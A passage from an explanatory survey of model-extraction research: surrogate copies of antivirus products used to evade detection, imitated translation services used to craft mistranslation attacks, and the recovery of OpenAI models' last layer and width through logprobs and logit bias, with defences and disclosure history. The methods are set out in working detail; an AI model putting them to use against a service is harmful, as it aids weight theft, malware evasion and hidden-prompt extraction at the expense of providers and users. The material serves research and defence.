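When the researchers altered malware in the regions the surrogates identified, it evaded the products 83.78% of the time on average, from 75% for ClamAV to 92% for Dr.Web. About 92% of the 48 altered programs they checked still worked. When they inserted the identified regions into harmless programs, nine of the eleven products raised false alarms, 81% of the time on average.

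Yang and colleagues also ran two general evasion methods on the same surrogates, using only the predicted verdicts, and these succeeded 9.43% and 20.87% of the time. Copying the verdicts accurately helped little by itself, and most of the success came from knowing which part of a file mattered.

The second of these methods, MalGuise, comes from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which reports success rates between 11% and 71% against five antivirus products. Three products appear in both papers. With surrogates, MalGuise succeeded less often than in the original test against ClamAV (6% vs. 32%) and McAfee (30% vs. 49%), but more often against Kaspersky (26% vs. 11%). The comparison is rough because the two teams used different files and probably different product versions, but it gives no sign that a surrogate reliably helps.

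Yang and colleagues also report no result without a surrogate to compare with the 83.78%. Finding the decisive bytes took about 67 scans per malicious file, and each product's training set contained about 100,000 such files, so this took about 6.7 million scans per product. An attacker with a few hundred files could look for the bytes in each of them directly, using far fewer scans. A surrogate trained on less data might have been nearly as good, but Yang and colleagues did not look for the smallest training set that would work. The advantage of a surrogate is that the attacker needs no further access to the product for each new file.

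Updates weakened the attack slowly. Yang and colleagues retested seven of the products after seven months, using files they had altered at the start. The average evasion rate had fallen by about 7 percentage points, and the largest fall was 16 points, for Windows Defender. Frequent updates may make a copy of Proofpoint's own filter useless, as the company argued, but they did not make copies of these products useless.

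All these rates are for scans of files that are not running. A product that misses a file in such a scan may still catch it when it runs, or after sending it to the maker's servers for analysis. Yang and colleagues tested neither, so they got files past one important layer of each product but did not show that those files could get past the rest of a customer's defenses.

They suggest that makers watch for suspicious series of scans and return misleading results, choose at random among several sets of detection patterns, and replace the patterns more often. They warn that some of these measures could make detection less accurate or slower. The paper includes no replies from the makers. Rigaki and Garcia's study did not name the products, so no maker had reason to reply to it. Proofpoint is the only vendor that responded to any of these attacks.

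## Imitated translation services

A copy of a translation service has to produce whole sentences, while a copy of a spam filter or an antivirus program only has to reproduce a score or a verdict. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, then used the copies to make the live services mistranslate. The researchers did not know the services' architectures or training data, and the services returned only text, without probabilities.

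Translation errors can have serious consequences. Wallace and colleagues mention that police arrested a person after Facebook mistranslated "good morning" in the person's Arabic post as "attack them".

### The cost and quality of the imitations

For English-to-German translation, Wallace and colleagues sent the services the English half of WMT14, a public collection of about 4.5 million sentence pairs. They trained an imitation of each service on its German translations, using Transformer Big, then a standard architecture for translation models.

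This many queries would cost an estimated $12,803 through Google's paid API and $6,000 through Bing's. An attacker could instead automate queries to the services' free public translation pages. At five seconds per sentence, this would take 6,207 machine hours and cost about $10 on the cheapest cloud machines. These estimates exclude the cost of training. The $10 estimate also depends on the service allowing millions of automated requests, though many public translation pages had no rate limit.

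The researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's words and short phrases match those of a human translation. The last column of the table uses the service's translation in place of the human one, so it measures how closely the imitation matches the service rather than how accurately it translates.

| Service | News: service | News: imitation | TED talks: service | TED talks: imitation | News: imitation compared with service |
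|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

Wallace and colleagues also imitated Google's translation from Nepali to English, using about 2.1 million sentences from Wikipedia and other web pages. The imitation scored 22.0, against 22.1 for Google and 15.1 for the best public system. Without Google's answers, an attacker would have had a much worse surrogate for this language pair. However, the researchers attacked only the English–German services, for which good public training data exists.

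### Differences in architecture and training data

To find out how much an attacker needs to know about the target, Wallace and colleagues trained their own target models to translate TED talks from German to English. They then made four imitations of one target, a Transformer, the type of network now common in language models. Two of the imitations learned from the target's translations of European Parliament proceedings, with three times as many sentences as the others. Two of the four were convolutional networks, an older type.

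| Imitation | BLEU on TED talks (target: 34.6) | BLEU compared with target |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, same source sentences | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| Same architecture, different sentences | 33.9 | 67.7 |
| Different architecture, same sentences | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Both different | 33.8 | 63.2 |

The translations were almost as good, but they resembled the target's less closely. Two Transformers trained separately on the same human translations, from different random starting points, scored 62.1 when compared with each other. An attacker who has neither the architecture nor the source sentences can therefore get about as close to the target as someone who trains a new model on the target's own data. This helps an attacker who cannot get that data, but the imitation is still far from an exact copy.

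Wallace and colleagues did not measure how these differences affect transfer. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) measured this for text classifiers built for the study from BERT, a public language model. On a classifier of news topics, every copy was between 89.9% and 91.0% accurate. When the copy and the target were the same size of BERT, attacks transferred 47.5% or 59.3% of the time, depending on the size. When the sizes differed, the rates fell to 37.2% and 42.7%. So a mismatch that barely affects a copy's accuracy can still make the copy much less useful for preparing an attack.

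### Four kinds of failure

Wallace and colleagues prepared their attacks on the imitations. They defined a loss L that falls as the imitation's output gets closer to the desired failure, and used its gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another:

ΔL ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

Here e is the imitation's vector for the current token, e′ is its vector for the replacement, and ∇L is the gradient with respect to e. These estimates are rough for text, so the researchers used them only to shortlist replacements, then ran those through the imitation to find the best.

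In a targeted flip, the attacker changes a few tokens so that a particular word in the translation becomes another. In one example, changing 100°F to 102°F in an English sentence made Google translate the temperature as 22°C. The researchers measured the attack by trying to turn a German word into its opposite in each of 200 news sentences.

The second kind of attack, malicious nonsense, garbles a hostile sentence without changing its translation. The input looks meaningless, but the service returns a readable threat. The measurements used the same 200 news sentences, so they show how often garbled text still gets the original translation, not how often a service returns a threat.

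| Attack | Result | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Worked on the imitation | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Targeted flip | Of those, also worked on the service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Targeted flip | Worked on both, out of all sentences | 19% | 10% | 18% |
| Malicious nonsense | Worked on the imitation | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Malicious nonsense | Of those, also worked on the service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
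| Malicious nonsense | Worked on both, out of all sentences | 15% | 13% | 10% |

(Multiplying the first two rates for each attack gives the third.)

The other two attacks each use a single phrase that an attacker has to find only once and can then add to any sentence. The first phrase was meant to spoil the whole translation. When the researchers added it to the 200 sentences, Systran's new translations scored only 5.46 BLEU against its original ones, where an unchanged translation would have scored 100. Adding the same number of random tokens lowered the score to about 60, so the choice of phrase caused a little over half of the damage. The second phrase was meant to make the service leave out both the phrase and whatever followed it. It worked on Bing for 76 of 100 combinations of an opening and an ending. These were by far the most successful attacks, but Wallace and colleagues tested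 each phrase on only one service.

### How much the imitation helped

Unlike most of the earlier studies, this one includes an attack without extraction. Wallace and colleagues trained a model with the same architecture on WMT14's public human translations instead of a service's outputs. Attacks prepared on this model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half the rate for the imitation. They do not say which attack this was, but it was probably malicious nonsense, which had a 17.5% rate with the imitation. Extraction would then have added about 9 percentage points. If each rate comes from about 176 attacks (88% of 200), the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

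The researchers report no such comparison for the two universal phrases, so phrases from a model trained on public data might have worked just as well.

They also did not try using the 4.5 million queries to search for attacks directly on the services. *Translate your gibberish* (Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2023) later found inputs that made Google, DeepL and Yandex produce wrong or offensive translations between Russian and English, using a search method that needs no gradients and no copy of the service. An attacker can also combine a public model with some access to the target. *TransFool* (2023) prepared its attacks with one public translation model and a few queries to a second, and did better against the second model than earlier attacks that had full access to it. Nobody has shown that imitation is the most efficient way to make a translation service fail.

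However, attacks can transfer poorly between models that have not copied each other. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on eight public translation systems, and counted an attack as successful only if it lowered the quality of the translation by a larger percentage than it changed the meaning of the original text. Without human translations to guide the attack, sets of paraphrases chosen on one system met this standard on another in only 2 of 56 pairings. Paraphrases chosen using the seven other systems together met it for four of the eight targets.

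Wallace and colleagues used a looser standard for targeted flips. They did not let the attack insert the intended mistranslation or its synonyms into the English text, but they did not report checking whether the edited sentences kept their meaning. Some of the flips may therefore have been reasonable translations of sentences whose meaning had changed.

### Why an attack can carry over

Two image classifiers that compute the same function have the same input gradients, even if their layers and weights differ. The link between function and gradient is less direct for text, because the attacker takes the gradient with respect to the imitation's token vectors, which differ from the service's. But the attacker sends the service only the finished text, so the two models need only respond similarly when one word replaces another.

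Two models with similar outputs can still respond differently to a change in input. For example, the functions f(x) and f(x) + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by as much as 10. An imitation may likewise match a translation service on ordinary sentences but react differently to an unusual word.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers one explanation for why separately trained models often fail on the same inputs. Data contains patterns that help a model predict the right answer but that a small change to the input can disrupt. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same brittle patterns, so an attack that exploits one of these patterns in the first model can also work on the second. This would account for the 8.8% transfer from a model trained only on public data. An imitation model learns from the service's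 own answers, including its mistakes, so it has more opportunity to pick up patterns peculiar to that service.

Demontis and colleagues found that when two classifiers of handwritten digits had better-aligned gradients, the alterations that worked best on each were more alike. Most attacks on individual sentences in the translation study failed to transfer, which suggests that the imitations shared only some of the services' weaknesses.

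### Translations chosen to mislead a copy

Wallace and colleagues also designed a defence that relies on most sentences having several good translations. When an attacker trains an imitation on the service's translation y, the gradient g of the training error determines how the imitation's parameters change. An alternative translation ỹ gives a different gradient, g̃. The defence searches for an acceptable alternative that makes the angle between g and g̃ as large as possible, so that the imitation learns in the wrong direction.

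1. The service produces its normal translation and 100 alternatives.
2. It discards alternatives whose BLEU score against the normal translation is below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
3. It computes the gradients on ten saved versions of a translation model of its own, because it does not know the attacker's model.
4. It returns the alternative with the largest angle. If no alternative passes the threshold, or the angle is small, it returns the normal translation.

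With the defence, the service returned its normal translation between 62% and 73% of the time. In one setting, the service's quality fell by 0.8 BLEU, from 34.6 to 33.8, while the imitation's fell by 1.8, from 34.5 to 32.7. The defence also reduced the transfer of malicious nonsense.

| Threshold | BLEU of imitation compared with target | Transfer to the target |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
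| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

Even a perfect defence against imitation would not reduce the transfer rate to zero. Attacks transferred 11.5% of the time between two models that were trained on separate halves of the data and had not copied each other. Imitation therefore added about 26.5 percentage points to the transfer rate, and the defence removed between 5.5 and 11 of those points.

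The researchers tested the defence only on models they had trained themselves, against an imitation that used the same architecture and source sentences as the target. They did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get around it. The defence also requires far more computation, since the service has to generate and evaluate 100 extra translations for each request. The researchers reported the vulnerabilities to the three companies and gave them the defence, but do not mention a reply. Zhou and colleagues found a wider lack of realistic tests. In the 120 studies of language-model services they examined, researchers had evaluated defences on production services less than half as often as attacks.

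Cruder alterations do more harm to the service's quality. In one experiment, He and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities that their news classifier returned. At the noise level that cut attack transfer from 47.5% to 20.0%, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 76.4%, while the copy still reached 89.0%. Diao and colleagues make the same criticism of output-altering defences in general, and newer methods try to avoid this loss of quality for ordinary users.

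### From translators to general assistants

The translation study shows that customers could copy a live text service from its answers alone and use the copy to make the service fail. But a translation service is easier to imitate than a general assistant. Every query asks for the same task, and every answer is a sentence with the same meaning as the query, so the imitation's output stays close to the service's even though several wordings are possible. A general assistant may write code in response to one query and give medical advice in response to the next, and two good answers to the same query may have little in common. Millions of answers would cover only a small part of what the assistant can do.

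Failure is also easy to define for a translator. The attacker can choose one German word in the translation and search for an input that changes it. To get an assistant to give a long answer to a request it should refuse, however, the attacker has to influence many words in a row, and the answer also has to be correct.

Wallace and colleagues describe no safety layer around the services they attacked. They suggest that a language model could detect the ungrammatical input of the malicious nonsense attack, but they did not test such a filter. Their transfer rates therefore do not account for attacks that an assistant's separate safety classifiers would block.

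Google Translate has changed since 2020. *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced that Google Translate would use Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, to translate between English and nearly 20 languages, including German. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that the new Advanced mode sometimes answered questions in the text instead of translating them, while the Classic mode did not. An imitation trained only on translations would have seen no examples of this behaviour.

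## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's language models

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered actual weights, which imitating a service does not reveal, from two of OpenAI's language models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They started at the output and recovered only the last layer, whereas the exact methods that work on small networks start at the input. They also measured the widths of three other OpenAI models, including two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo.

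### Why the logits reveal the width

Let h be the model's width, l the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and g the internal vector, or hidden vector, that it computes for a prompt. The last layer is a matrix W with l rows and h columns, which turns g into the logits:

z = W · g

The vocabulary is much larger than the width h. The list of logits z is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, with the numbers in g as the weights, so for every prompt z lies in the h-dimensional subspace that these columns span. Similarly, each point on a flat sheet of paper in a room has three coordinates, but two directions are enough to reach all the points on the sheet.

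Suppose an attacker collects the logits for n prompts and writes them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of the n hidden vectors, then Q = W · H. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Carlini and colleagues show that the rank of Q is h, provided that W and H both have rank h. The proof has two steps:

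1. Every column of Q is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so Q has at most h independent columns.
2. H has h independent columns. Call the matrix of these columns H′. If the matching columns of Q were dependent, there would be a list of weights c, not all zero, with W · H′ · c = 0. The columns of W are independent, so W turns only the zero vector into zero, and H′ · c must be zero. That contradicts the independence of the columns in H′. So Q has at least h independent columns.

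The attacker can therefore find h by collecting more than h answers and counting how many are linearly independent, without seeing W or the hidden vectors.

The condition on W and H could fail if a model used fewer dimensions than its design provides. This happened with GPT-2 Small, one of six downloadable models on which Carlini and colleagues tested the method. The model has a width of 768, but the attack gave 757. They inspected the model and found that it uses only 757 dimensions at its usual numerical precision. For the other five models, the largest of which has a width of 8,192, the result was within one of the true width.

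### A model with four tokens

For example, an invented model has the tokens A, B, C and D and a width of two. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
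| D | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

For every token, the third logit is twice the first minus the second, so only two of the three lists of logits are linearly independent. Three unrelated lists of four numbers would almost certainly all be independent, so the model's width is two.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact weighted sum of the others. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of splitting a matrix into perpendicular directions. SVD gives each direction a singular value, which measures how far the answers spread along it. In the example, the singular values are 6.71, 5.48 and 0. With rounding errors, the zeros become small positive numbers, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the singular values. On Pythia 1.4B, a downloadable model, the number of large singular values rose with the number of queries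 but stopped at 2,048, the model's width.

The drop is hard to hide with random noise. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added noise to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64. The width was still visible even when the noise was as large as the logits, although the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits specifically to prevent an attacker from estimating the rank.

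### From the width to the weights

The attacker in the example already has a version of W, because the logits for the first two prompts form a matrix equal to W · G, where G is the two-by-two matrix of the two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know G, but has recovered W in every other respect.

The general method uses SVD again, because it draws on all the answers and so gives a more precise result. SVD factors the collected logits as

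Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

where Σ contains the h large singular values and the columns of U and V are perpendicular and of length one. Since Q is also W · H, multiplying both expressions by V gives

U · Σ = W · (H · V)

The attacker can calculate the left side. On the right, H · V is the unknown h-by-h matrix G. So U · Σ is the last layer multiplied by G.

No further queries can reveal G. If a developer doubled every number in W and adjusted the earlier layers to halve every hidden vector's length, the logits would stay the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix S, W · S with the hidden vectors S⁻¹ · g gives the same logits as W with g. Carlini and colleagues proved that a transformer's earlier layers can be adjusted to produce these new hidden vectors. If the model rescales its hidden vectors to a fixed length, as most models do, S must preserve length, so it can only be a rotation or a reflection.

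The uncertainty is small compared with what the attacker learns. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, G has about an eighth as many numbers as W. But W contains only about 2% of the model's parameters.

### Logits that the API did not show

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. A large enough bias could bring any token into the top five.

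The returned logprob still isn't the logit. If z_i is the logit of token i and b_i its bias, the API returns

y_i = z_i + b_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j + b_j)

The last term depends on every logit and changes whenever the attacker changes a bias. However, it is the same for all tokens in one answer. Carlini and colleagues therefore kept the model's likeliest token, R, in the list as a reference and added a bias B to another token i. Subtracting one logprob from the other removes the shared term:

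z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Suppose an API for the four-token model returns only the top two logprobs. For prompt 1, it returns −0.494 for C and −1.494 for A, so A's logit is 1 below C's. To find B's logit, which is missing from the output, the attacker adds 5 to it, and the API now returns −0.072 for B and −3.072 for C. B's original logit minus C's is therefore −0.072 + 3.072 − 5 = −2, which agrees with the true values of 1 and 3. The same step for D also gives −2. The attacker now has the logits of A, B, C and D relative to C: −1, −2, 0 and −2. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so an attacker can recover only the relative values.

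Each answer gives five logprobs, one of which belongs to the reference token, so each query yields four new logits. A complete set for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by collecting logits at several positions in a single answer. An attacker who wants only the width also needs fewer queries, because logits for slightly more than h tokens are enough to find the rank.

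### Extraction without logprobs

To block this attack, a provider might stop showing logprobs for biased tokens, as OpenAI did after Carlini and colleagues reported it. But customers who can still set a bias can learn the logits from which token the model outputs.

In the example, C's logit is 2 higher than B's, so the model chooses B as soon as B's bias exceeds 2. An attacker can find this point by trying a bias of 50, then 25, halving the remaining range each time. Ten queries narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1. This works only if the service always picks the highest-scoring token, a setting that many APIs offer. Carlini and colleagues also developed a faster method that biases many tokens in each query and uses the chosen token to narrow the range for all of them.

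| What the API allows | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs and a freely chosen bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One logprob and a bias of either 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No logprobs; attacker tests one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| No logprobs; attacker tests many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without logprobs, the best attack needs about 15 times as many queries. Future methods are unlikely to reduce that number much, because an answer that only names a token carries little information. Carlini and colleagues calculated a lower bound of about 3 queries per logit at 18 bits of precision, assuming that a model's logits are spread evenly over their range.

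All of these attacks need a logit bias, so a provider can stop them by removing it. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as the one that controls how randomly the service picks tokens, might also leak logits.

### Results on five OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues attacked only the five production models they had advance permission to attack. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they recovered for all five were exactly right.

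| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer | Error in the extracted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not extracted |

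(The costs are upper limits. The error is the root mean square difference from OpenAI's actual weights.)

Before measuring the error, Carlini and colleagues chose the matrix G that brought their weights closest to the real ones. This could not have made a wrong matrix fit well, because they could adjust only one or two thousand unknowns to fit each column of W, which contains tens of thousands of numbers. For the downloadable models, a randomly initialised matrix had an error of about 0.02.

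Carlini and colleagues are inconsistent about what they extracted. In the main text, they write that the layer-stealing attack worked on all five models, but in a note to the results table they explain that they did not carry it out on three of them, to keep the weights secure. The abstract gives a cost of under $2,000 for the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo, which matches the estimate for the instruct version, but the estimate for the 1106 version is four times as high. Much of the difference probably comes from extra tokens. They report that gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens to each query, when the attack itself needed as few as two.

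The attack was inexpensive but required many queries. Extracting the last layer took up to 20 million queries for ada and up to 40 million for babbage, about ten times as many as finding the width. The estimate for either version of gpt-3.5-turbo is up to 400 million. At a hypothetical 100 queries a second, 20 million would take just over two days and 400 million more than six weeks. OpenAI had approved the extraction, and one of the researchers, Eric Wallace, worked there, so the experiment doesn't show whether OpenAI would have noticed an unannounced attacker.

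Carlini and colleagues also found that ada and babbage normalise their hidden vectors with LayerNorm. This common method first subtracts the average from each vector, which removes one dimension. When the researchers subtracted the average answer from all the answers, the rank fell by one, as it should for a model with LayerNorm. They could not try this on the gpt-3.5-turbo models because they had already deleted the data.

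### A second team and the signatures in a model's outputs

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, discovered the same leak independently. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers treated this as an upper limit on the model's width, because faulty answers would add spurious dimensions, and guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two. OpenAI has confirmed only the widths that Carlini and colleagues found. It asked them not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo, so outsiders can't check the guess against those results.

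Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in using the leak to hold providers to account. Two different models produce logits in different subspaces, so the subspace works as a signature. In one test, they compared an output from a small Pythia model with the subspaces of several versions of that model saved during training. The output fitted only the version that had produced it. A customer could use such a test to detect that a provider had quietly changed its model or was selling somebody else's.

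Knowing the subspace also reduces the number of API calls needed for each later answer. Once the attacker has h complete, independent answers, every further answer is a weighted sum of them, so h of its logits are enough to calculate the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, a full set of probabilities would then take about 800 calls instead of at least 20,000. Because one person could do the initial work and publish the result for others to use, they doubt that the slowness of extraction without logprobs is enough to keep an API safe.

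However, a subspace is easy to forge as a signature, because anyone who knows it can calculate new lists of logits that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposed a signature that is harder to copy. In models that rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length, the possible hidden vectors lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches and turns this sphere into an ellipse with many dimensions, and the logits lie on its surface. Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on downloadable models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The ellipse identified the right source even after they adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' subspaces.

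Every known method of forging this signature requires an attacker to recover the ellipse. The number of answers needed grows with the square of the model's width, and the cost of collecting them grows slightly faster than the cube of the width. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the answers would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming its width is 4,650. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model twice as wide takes 64 times as long. Extrapolating from small models, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their computers. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) points out that they showed only that the ellipse is hard to recover. There might be an easier way to produce a single fake output that lies on it.

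An attacker could use the ellipse to learn more about W, because it reduces the unknown matrix G to a rotation or reflection. But G has no effect on the model's answers, so this would not help the attacker predict them.

### What the last layer offers an attacker

Carlini and colleagues did not try the stolen layer in an attack, and they see no immediate practical consequences of learning it. The formula for the gradient shows what the layer contributes. If L is the loss and x the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, the chain rule gives

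∂L/∂x = (∂g/∂x)ᵀ · Wᵀ · ∂L/∂z

The attacker can calculate ∂L/∂z from the model's answer and knows W up to the matrix G. From these, the attacker can work out how the hidden vector would have to change for the model to produce a particular token. But ∂g/∂x depends on the missing layers, so the attacker doesn't know which words would produce that hidden vector.

The attacker could try different prompts and see how close each one comes to producing the desired token. This takes one query per prompt if the attacker reads that token's logprob directly. With the same access, using W would take about 256 queries per prompt, because working out ada's hidden vector requires 1,024 logits and each query gives four. W saves queries only if an attack needs the scores of most of the vocabulary.

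There is also no known way to continue from the last layer to the one below. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious method, because the rest of the model is not linear. Khilar argues that much of the next layer is impossible to recover. In a toy network, Khilar changed 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in a weight matrix beneath the last layer without changing any output. Most of the weights had no effect because the network's inputs varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions, but a real model may use more of its dimensions. An attacker does not need weights that never affect an output, because any set of weights that gives the same outputs would be just as good for preparing an attack. The practical difficulty is finding such a set.

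An attacker could still use the layer indirectly, by building a surrogate of the same width with the stolen W as its last layer and training the rest to reproduce the target's hidden vectors. Each answer would then provide thousands of numbers to learn from, instead of the few words in a plain-text answer. This might make the surrogate more faithful, but the attacker would still have to learn about 98% of the weights in a model like the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

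Some models also have tokens that can never be the most likely choice, whatever the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker can identify these tokens from the subspace alone, and suggest that the attacker could use them to provoke unexpected behaviour. They did not test this on a live model. Grivas and colleagues found in 2022 that such tokens are rare in practice.

The signature may be the most useful part to an attacker. If a closed service's logits lie in the subspace of a downloadable model, the service almost certainly runs that model or a version with the same last layer. An attacker can then use the downloadable model to prepare attacks on the service. The subspaces would still match if the provider had hidden instructions in the prompt or fine-tuned only the earlier layers. Fine-tuning the whole model would break the exact match, so a service that doesn't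 match may still run a fine-tuned version of the model. Finlayson and colleagues proposed this test to catch companies that break a model's licence, and did not use it to prepare an attack.

### Hidden prompts and the search for a later attack

No published study seems to show a layer stolen from a live model helping to make that model fail, although a brief literature search may have missed one.

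The closest work recovers a model's hidden prompt, such as the instructions a company places before its customers' messages. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from the logprobs of the answer. An earlier inverter had used the logprobs for the whole vocabulary, but only for the first token of the answer. Nazir and colleagues needed only slightly more than h logprobs for each token of the answer, because the logits lie in an h-dimensional subspace and so this smaller set contains the same information. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they put this at about 4,600 logprobs per token, compared with more than 100,000 for the earlier method. This allowed them to use up to 64 tokens of the answer.

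On Llama 2 Chat, a downloadable model, the inverter recovered 51% of the prompts in the main test word for word, while the best previous method recovered 23%. On requests for code, which came from a different collection than the training prompts, the rates were 60% and 17%. Almost all of the improvement came from using more of the answer. With logprobs for only the first token, the inverter recovered 24% of the prompts in the main test.

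This attack does not need W, but it gives the model's width a practical use, because an attacker has to know the width roughly to decide how many logprobs to collect. But the attack only reveals a prompt and does not make the model do anything its operator didn't intend. It was also much less successful on the instructions that companies would most want to hide. The words it recovered overlapped with the real ones by 38% on one collection of these instructions and by 34% on another.

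Nazir and colleagues did not run the attack on a closed service, where training the inverter would be a serious obstacle. They trained theirs on the target's answers to 2 million prompts, using 16 or more tokens of each answer. To collect the same data from gpt-3.5-turbo at four logprobs per query, an attacker would need about 37 billion queries. The attacker could avoid these queries by training the inverter on a downloadable model and using it on another, but this worked poorly. When they moved an inverter from Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer, it scored 38% for overlapping words in the main test, compared with 61% for a method that uses only the text of the answer.

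### Two open questions

Carlini and colleagues end by asking how dangerous these attacks are and whether they threaten a model more than ordinary access already does, since anyone with access can train an approximate copy. Finlayson and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2024. In their view, knowing the width does not let a competitor recover the whole last layer or build a better model, and cheaper access to full probabilities only makes known attacks more efficient. They concluded that the benefits for accountability outweigh the harm.

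Neither team compared a stolen layer with an approximate copy as a starting point for an attack. Wallace and colleagues found a modest gain from imitating Google's translation service, but the effect of having ada's last layer on the success of an attack is unknown. Extracting that layer took up to about four times as many queries as the imitation, but it cost far less because each query contained only a few tokens.

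Researchers could measure the effect without attacking a closed service by using a downloadable model, whose last layer they can read directly. They would train two surrogates of the model and give only one of them the real last layer. Both would be allowed the same total number of queries, including those needed to extract the layer. If attacks prepared on the surrogate with the real layer transferred to the original model no more often than attacks prepared on the other, stealing the layer would not help with this kind of attack.

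## How providers changed their APIs after the last-layer attack

Carlini and colleagues first thought of the last-layer attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023 they realised it would work on commercial language models, and by November they had a working version. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. They then waited the 90 days that researchers usually give companies to fix a security flaw. Google changed its API first, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers published the attack later that month.

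Both companies limited how customers could combine logprobs with logit bias. OpenAI still let customers set a bias, but the bias no longer affected the top logprobs that the API returned. Carlini and colleagues say that such limits make the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible.

### Why the attack needs logit bias

Anthropic's API had never offered logit bias, so its models were never exposed to this attack, which can't work from logprobs alone. Each prompt produces a new hidden vector of h unknown numbers (4,096 for the smallest LLaMA model), and an API that shows five logprobs gives the attacker at most five equations about them. Each prompt therefore adds far more unknowns than equations, and almost any last layer would fit the API's answers. With logit bias, the attacker can bring other tokens into the top five and read thousands of logits for the same prompt.

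An attacker without access to logprobs or logit bias could estimate each token's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the token appears. But a token with a one-in-a-billion probability would take billions of responses to measure.

### Restrictions on logit bias

Removing logit bias stops every version of the attack that Carlini and colleagues developed. But developers use the setting to keep answers in a fixed format, or to imitate fine-tuning without changing the model.

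Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list of tokens that the model must not produce. Customers could still keep certain words out of their chatbots' answers but could no longer make other words more likely. Carlini and colleagues say a block-list would prevent their attack, but this probably holds only if the list is short or the API hides logprobs. Otherwise, a customer could block thousands of tokens and see the logprobs of the next most likely ones.

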